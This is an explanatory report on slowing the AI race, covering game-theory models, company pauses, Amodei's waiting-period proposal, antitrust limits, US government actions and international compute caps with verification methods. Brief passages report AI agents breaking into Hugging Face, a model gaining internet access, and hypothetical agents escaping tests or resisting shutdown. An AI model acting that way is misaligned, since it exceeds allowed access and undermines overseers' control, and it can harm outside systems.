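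Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, estimate how bad losing control would have to be before self-interested states stopped. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable, their formulas give these results:

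| Harm from losing control, compared with the benefit of a safe win | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times as large | Race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Pause if the other state pauses |
| More than 8.9 times | Pause whatever the other state does |

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident of winning a sprint. A state that is well ahead may pause while the other races to overtake it.

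Almost anyone would consider extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but leaders act on the harm they expect, and many don't expect extinction. The model's assumptions also favor a moratorium. It assumes that pausing removes all the risk and that one of the states still eventually wins safely. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

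The assurance game probably describes superintelligence better, at least for anyone who takes loss of control seriously. But building the next commercial model looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because it could bring large profits and adds only a little to the risk of catastrophe. Companies could race through a series of such models and reach the truly dangerous one without slowing down.

Both sides also have to see the danger. If American leaders ranked the outcomes as in the assurance game and Chinese leaders ranked them as in the prisoner's dilemma, China would race, and the United States, expecting this, would race too. An agreement among scientists about the risk is therefore much more useful if it includes scientists each government trusts.

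### When a race is already under way

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion: the size of a catastrophe that would harm everyone has no effect on when developers deploy AGI. Suppose deployment costs 1, has an even chance of being safe, and would otherwise cause harm of 10 to everyone. A developer that deploys first, with a prize of *V*, can expect 0.5*V* − 5 − 1. If its rival deploys first and takes the whole prize, it can expect −5. The expected harm of 5 is the same in both cases, so each developer prefers to go first whenever *V* is more than 2.

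Developers deploy once the prize is worth 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If the harm rose from 10 to 100, developers would still deploy at 2, but the expected value would be positive only above 102.

The harm cancels out because Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting can't prevent the disaster. Tan says Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes the choice once a race is under way. The two models reach different conclusions, but in the RAND model too, the harm from a catastrophe doesn't change the choice of a country whose rival is already accelerating. Warnings can therefore persuade developers who are able to stop together, but not a developer who is sure the others will continue.

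Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Axios reports that OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face break-in. But development at Anthropic kept speeding up.

Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the prize to eliminate the suicide region. Few investors would put money into a race on those terms, but a smaller share would still reduce the pressure. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model to any number of developers and proposes a way to make cooperation between pairs of them profitable, which it currently is not.

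### More developers and better information

Restraint gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose a developer in the assurance game has four rivals instead of one, and the agreement fails if any of them races. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is about 65.6%. The developer therefore races, because this is just below the two-thirds chance it requires before holding back.

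*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

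Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If ability and risk-taking matter equally, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
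|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful. Merging teams therefore usually reduces the danger. But when teams know only their own ability, and ability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. This is because the winner is more likely to be a very able team that can be cautious and still win.

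Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can increase the risk. A team will cut corners to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind, but it has no particular reason to if it knows nothing. Shared interests reduce the risk in every case, and halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability eliminates the risk.

These percentages are not forecasts, because teams in the model cannot agree to stop, and a disaster is never worse for them than a hated rival's victory. The result about information is still a useful warning for anyone designing inspections. Companies can see from public rankings of AI systems how close their rivals are, and in the model this knowledge encourages them to take risks. An inspector who reported only whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit would reveal much less.

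### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can go too far even without rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everyone wants what is best for all, and any member can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on personal judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because it takes only one person who underestimates the harm.

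Suppose a project is too dangerous to attempt, but each group able to attempt it has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed. With five groups, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty, it is 88%. He Jiankui's edited babies are an example, since most scientists able to edit embryos had judged it too early to start a pregnancy with one.

The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they always made the same judgment, the chance would stay at 10% however many groups there were. But one company's decision to proceed puts pressure on the others, making each more likely to go ahead wrongly.

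Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse*, a group could decide together, discuss the decision before anyone acts, or expect members to defer to the others' judgment.

These remedies can also block good work. If twenty groups all had to approve a beneficial project, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the project would be blocked 88% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends people who act without general consent. A majority vote avoids much of the risk of both blocking good projects and allowing bad ones. With five independent groups and the same 10% error rate, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time, though the group would need a way to make the minority comply.

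Most research is safer when many people decide independently what to pursue, because others can correct a bad experiment but may never learn what a forbidden one would have shown. The case for following a shared decision is stronger for AGI, because a mistaken delay does harm but can usually be reversed, while the damage from an uncontrolled superintelligence might be permanent.

### Why private agreement is not enough

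Ilse, the hypothetical researcher, might work in a field where nearly everyone wants to slow down and still see no sign that anyone will. Suppose she and her counterpart at a rival company are in the assurance game, where each needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will stop before stopping too. She is 80% sure that he wants to stop. But she thinks he sees only a 50% chance that she wants to, and if so, he will race. She should therefore race too, even though she is confident that he agrees with her.

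Common knowledge of what both want would solve this problem. Unlike private conversations, a public statement can create it, because every signer can see who else signed and knows that the others can see it too. John Schulman gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement was also a signal between companies.

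But the signers made it common knowledge only that they wanted the option of slowing down, not that they would use it. Nearly all the early signers were at American companies, so the statement also did little to build common knowledge between the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

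### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge goes further, because those who sign it promise to act once enough others have promised the same. If two developers in the assurance game each pledge to restrain themselves only if the other pledges too, neither can end up restraining itself alone. A developer that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs. If either refuses, both race and the developer gets 2, so signing can help a developer but can't hurt it.

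The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma, but only if both sides keep their word. Once the pledge takes effect, each could get 5 instead of 4 by breaking it, so they would also need inspections or penalties. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise between states would hold if their survival depended on breaking it.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal from May 2026, would apply the idea to individuals. It suggests first surveying researchers about the terms they would accept. Those who then signed a pledge would agree to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at the leading companies did the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would verify their employment and publish running totals of signers at each company, without naming the companies.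 It would reveal the signers' names only if the pledge took effect.

Even if the pledge never took effect, its running totals would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice if others did too, which the surveys and open letters don't measure.

The practical obstacles are serious:

- Signers could lose their income or their jobs. Some foreign researchers in the United States would then have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor.
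- The proposal includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, but their researchers could face government scrutiny and worse penalties than dismissal.
- The organisers would have to confirm where people work without exposing them to their employers, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to do this.
- One commenter estimated that less cautious companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need their researchers too.

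The threshold is also hard to choose. If it is too low, the signers give up their work while most of the industry carries on. If it is 1,000 and only 900 researchers are willing, nobody stops, even though 900 senior researchers might have been enough to delay the next models considerably.

Companies could make similar pledges. *AI companies' commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends conditional commitments for measures that would be useful if every leading company adopted them but costly and ineffective for one alone. Such a pledge would address the reason companies most often give for not slowing down, but it could be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause.

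## How could companies and a single government slow development?

Any AI company can lawfully slow development alone, though rivals may need legal permission to slow down together. A government can order every company on its territory to slow down. The main mechanisms differ in who triggers them and who decides when they end.

| Mechanism | Trigger | What it limits | How outsiders can tell | How it ends |
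|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause clause in a safety policy | The company finds a model too dangerous for its safeguards | Training and release of stronger models | Mostly from what the company publishes | The company judges its safeguards adequate |
| Pause after an incident | The company's own decision | Whatever work the company chooses | The company's own account | The company decides |
| Waiting period | A developer finishes a much stronger model | Use of that model to build the next one | Dated records and inspectors | A set number of days passes |
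| Power to block models | An agency finds an unacceptable risk | Release, internal use or training | Compulsory tests and inspectors | The agency is satisfied |
| Moratorium by law | Congress passes it | All "advanced" development | Depends on the law | A new regulator sets rules |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department issues an order | Availability of a particular model | Customers lose access | The department relents |

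### Pauses that companies impose on themselves

Anthropic used to have the best-known pause clause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

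Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to be tempted, and the promise was meant to bind Anthropic for the same reason.

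Anthropic's replacement policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back regardless of what its rivals do. The assurance game predicts this choice for a developer that expects the others to race, but the change made later promises harder to believe. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

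OpenAI has since paused twice, both times after a failure of its own. In August it halted parts of its frontier development because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Axios reported. Another Axios report, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, described the halt as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

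On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next models from November until January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. More than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior capabilities researchers.

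These cases show that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. But OpenAI's two pauses totaled less than four weeks, and the company still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No leading company has yet shown that it could withstand a delay of a year.

A self-imposed pause also does little to reassure rivals that might want to slow down too, because they learn of it from the company itself, which can end it at any time.

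### Amodei's plan

The first step of Amodei's September plan addresses that problem. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic already publishes risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by the writer Brittney Ball in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Evaluators would not slow development themselves, but they could tell others whether a company had slowed down. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

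In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and the United States would keep its export controls on China. Amodei writes that the steps need not happen in that order and that some may be much harder than others.

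His November essay turned the plan into an outline for a US law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training.
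- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Capability thresholds.** The law would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants the law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. As of early December, this was an outline by a company head, with no bill attached.

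Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh. Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), says even this short delay gives people more time to study a new model and stops it from immediately starting to improve the next one.

### What a waiting period would slow

Suppose that Ilse, the hypothetical researcher, works at a company whose current model lets its staff do research at twice the speed they could manage without AI. A new model would raise this to 2.5 times. The next model after that will take 225 days' worth of unaided research, which is 90 days of work with the new model's help. Under a 60-day wait, the schedule would look like this:

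1. **Day 0.** The company finishes the new model. Evaluators can test it, and the safety team can use it. Ilse has to continue with the old one.
2. **Day 60.** Ilse and her colleagues have done 120 days' worth of research, when the new model would have let them do 150. They can now switch to it.
3. **Day 102.** They have done the remaining 105 days' worth at the faster speed, and the next model is ready 12 days late.

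The 60-day wait delays the company by only 12 days because research continues with the old model in the meantime. If the old model is too slow to finish the work during the wait, the delay equals the wait multiplied by (1 − old speed ÷ new speed), so a bigger jump in ability means a longer delay.

| Length of wait | Delay if the new model speeds research by 25% | Delay if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
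| 14 days | 2.8 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days |

The delays also add up. If each later model were 25% faster but needed 25% more research, ten models under a 60-day wait would put the company 120 days behind.

More elaborate models give results of a similar size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post for the same group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty,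 and they are not independent because both analyses rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that his proposal would delay development by about a third of a year. If the delay grew roughly in proportion to the wait in his proposal, delaying development by a full year would require a wait of about six months. The agency in Amodei's outline might have the power to impose that.

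Lifland expects much less from Anthropic's postponed pretraining, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The postponement could still achieve its stated purpose, since better protection for the weights is useful however soon dangerous capabilities arrive.

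A waiting period would not stop companies from buying chips or their researchers from looking for better methods with the help of older models. It also would not bind developers abroad. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, wants the waiting period to start only when a company releases the model to the public. He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with customers certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. Under that rule, Anthropic's pause in general releases would also have kept the unreleased models out of capabilities research.

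*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then use the model only for safety testing until the wait is over. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. The hash would establish when the wait began, but it could not show that nobody had secretly used the model, so somebody would still have to inspect the company's records.

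Developers might also avoid the rule by improving their models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the one before. annawang's version compares each model with the last one to complete its wait, so that small steps eventually add up to a large one.

### Is the plan too weak?

Most published criticism is that Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the plan depends on the assumption that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Anthropic hopes competitors will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that racing to stay ahead encourages them to copy its speed too, and that a company in second place can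 also set a good example. Amodei accepts the last point, but says a leader's example has more influence.

This objection is more to Anthropic's strategy than to the proposed law, parts of which Mowshowitz supports. He agrees that states should remain free to regulate frontier AI and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to the 14-day wait. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude led to an AI that nobody could stop, the waits would delay that AI by 84 days. This estimate is generous to Anthropic because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In the example of Ilse's company, six such waits would cause a delay of about 17 days. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt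 the longer wait unless its rivals do. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, so he would reject this description of his company.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. He supports compulsory risk assessments, testing and evaluators, and sees the longer wait as a good start. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal.

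Amodei's capability thresholds have a different weakness. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover criticises the related idea that a company should have to convince auditors that each model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval.

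The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance without deciding whether any model was safe. But the cap would restrict research less as researchers learned to do more with the same chips, so somebody would have to keep lowering it.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how much smarter than people AI may become. This limit could rise as safety techniques improve. Reece sums up the difference by saying that Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, and the OpenAI leaders about how far. A country could adopt both kinds of limit, but regulators would find it much easier to count days than to measure how far a system's intelligence exceeds a person's.

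### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors agree to limit what they produce. A good motive may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down by calling their race too dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

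A company that decides on its own to slow down has not joined an agreement, even if it decides after hearing that a rival has slowed down. But it can be hard to tell independent decisions from an unspoken deal. On 21 September, nine days after the heads of four companies endorsed pacing, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the companies had coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. One obvious defence is that none of the company heads committed to a particular speed.

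The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, but the Trump administration is unsympathetic and has called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some critics of the industry agree with him. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

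Lawyers also disagree about whether companies need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. The answer probably depends on what the companies want to do. They would run little legal risk by sharing incident reports or methods for testing models, but an agreement not to train a stronger model before June looks much more like a limit on output.

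Companies would need Congress to exempt such an agreement from antitrust law. Regulators can say that they do not intend to prosecute, but private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages. A narrow exemption might let companies agree only on the length of a waiting period, forbid any discussion of prices or wages, require a government official to attend meetings, and expire after a year. A rough precedent dates from 2020, when the government let medical suppliers coordinate their response to the pandemic under official supervision.

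A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other. They can lobby for such a law together, since courts generally protect joint appeals to government from antitrust claims.

### What the US government has done

Several proposals have reached Congress, though it has not yet passed a law to slow AI development. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of the bipartisan Great American AI Act, according to a commentary by Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology. The same week, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act followed that summer.

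Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the strictest proposal. It would permanently ban superintelligence and halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules. In a September poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, 68% supported the idea and 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reports. Among Republicans, 63% supported it.

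In practice, much would depend on the ban's scope and on the new regulator. Common Dreams describes the ban as covering systems that can both surpass human cognition and resist being shut down, so a developer might argue that its own system was exempt because it could be shut down. An administration that disliked the halt could rush out weak rules to end it, and one that never appointed anyone to the regulator would prolong it indefinitely.

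As of 10 September, the sponsors were about to introduce the bill. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. That Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh notes. But President Trump could veto a slowdown, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

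The administration's own approach is voluntary. On 29 September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) with leading companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These measures would slow training only if an auditor found a problem and the company chose to act on it.

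Yet the government has already done much more than this without a new law. An executive order in June set up what it called a voluntary framework for giving officials access to top models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and calls the result a de facto licensing system.

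The June order shows that officials can take a frontier model off the market quickly, and that a company will comply. It is weaker evidence that they could slow development, because keeping a model from customers does not by itself stop the company from training the next one. The process was also opaque. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any procedure could prevent disputes while the science of assessing risk is so immature, but he would still rather the government decide than the companies.

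How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead over China. Parekh reports that Amodei puts American companies at most six to twelve months ahead of China's in most cases. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait would fit within that lead, but the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September probably would not, unless China slowed down too.

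## How could states agree on a pause and check that it is kept?

A pause could outlast the American lead only if China took part, and if only those two countries stopped, a third would eventually catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause would gain around six months if the United States stopped alone and a couple of years if China joined. The report includes the full text of a draft agreement. Any such agreement has to specify what to limit, who must join, how inspectors check compliance, what happens after a breach, and who may end the pause.

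### Three designs

MIRI's draft would stop the largest training runs as soon as it took effect. Its main provisions are:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
- For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
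- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days.
- States would ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

People could keep using existing models. The cap on training is deliberately low, at about a third of the computing already used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should err on the side of caution because nobody can predict which scale of training will produce a dangerous model.

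Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a similar cap, under which only a single international project could train models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The project would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to build versions that it could prove safe, and move to stronger ones only if it succeeded. Member states would share the benefits, such as medical discoveries. According to *Taking control* (2023), the project's researchers would not have to race anyone, because the cap would stop others from building such models.

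Under a standby agreement, states would negotiate the limits and inspections now, but the pause would begin only when agreed warning signs appeared. The closest detailed proposal is the "conditional" treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable, rather than relying on a fixed list of warning signs.

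| | MIRI's draft | MAGIC | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a halt begins | When the agreement takes effect | When the agreement takes effect | When auditors find an unacceptable risk |
| Who may build stronger models | Nobody | One international project | Developers that pass their audits |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | The member states | A network of AI safety institutes |
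| How development continues | Both countries agree to relax the limits | The project proves its current models safe | The audits find the risks acceptable |

MAGIC would let scientists keep learning from stronger models during the pause, but its members would have to trust one institution with the world's most powerful technology. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a project could become powerful compared with any single member state, which gives states a reason not to create it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed laboratory.

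A standby agreement would be the easiest to sign, because a government that doubts the danger would expect never to have to stop. But the warning signs are difficult to recognise. Suppose the parties had agreed to pause if AI agents escaped a test and attacked outside systems. The break-in at Hugging Face would seem to have met that condition, but LeCun and Amodei still disagreed about how alarming it was. Audits do not give a clear answer either. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to start with the evidence that would persuade policymakers to intervene, then design tests that could produce it.

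Scher and colleagues also object to waiting because once a model is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires much more intrusive checks. In 2025 they thought it was not obvious that running existing models would bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption is less plausible now that AI does a growing share of AI research. An agreement signed today would need to control research done by existing models, something the 2025 draft could largely leave out.

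### Who has to join

An agreement would need the United States and China because their companies lead the field. A few other places matter because they control the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make the specialised memory. If these suppliers sold only to members of the agreement, most countries would have a strong reason to join.

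Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent this. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities through a separate arrangement with the United States and the inspection agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The suppliers' leverage over China may not last, because China is developing its own supply chain. China would therefore also need other reasons to join the agreement.

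### How a compute cap ages

A compute cap limits what models can do only indirectly. Developers find ways to get the same results with less computing, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a March 2024 study that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations after two years would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall ninefold, to about 1.1 × 10²³. The exemption for small clusters would also become less safe. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so they would reach the lower caps much sooner:

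| Years after signing | Cap that holds capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After two years, the parties would have to register any group of two or more such chips to keep the original two-year margin. After five years, even a single unregistered chip would reduce the margin below two years.

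Progress may also be faster than the 2024 estimate, which predates the automation of much AI research. METR estimates that capabilities in general are improving at twice the earlier rate at Anthropic. If the same were true of efficiency, it would grow ninefold a year, and the cap would have to fall 81-fold in two years. Efficiency could also jump suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own.

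Someone therefore needs the authority to lower the cap quickly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, would have member states review the limit at least once a year. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give an international agency the power to lower it. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical staff could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A yearly meeting is probably too slow, since one missed year would let capability grow as much as it would from a threefold increase in computing.

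### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computers do only what their owners report, and that nobody has large undeclared computers. Each available method helps with part of this work.

| Method | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Who bought new chips and where they went | The location of some chips sold before tracking began | Feasible now |
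| Satellites | Large data centres | Most small facilities, or what any facility is computing | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Whether the load is AI or, say, a factory | Feasible now if utilities cooperate |
| On-site inspection | How many chips are present and whether they are running | The exact computation, without other tools | Feasible now, but intrusive |
| Sensors outside the chip | Power use and data traffic typical of training | Still uncertain against a determined state | Designs and bench tests |
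| Mechanisms on the chip | How much computing a chip does, and of what kind | Activity on older chips that lack them | Years away in a secure form |
| Re-running declared work | False reports of how someone trained a model | Work that nobody declared | Research systems |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects whose staff all keep quiet | Feasible now, with legal protection |

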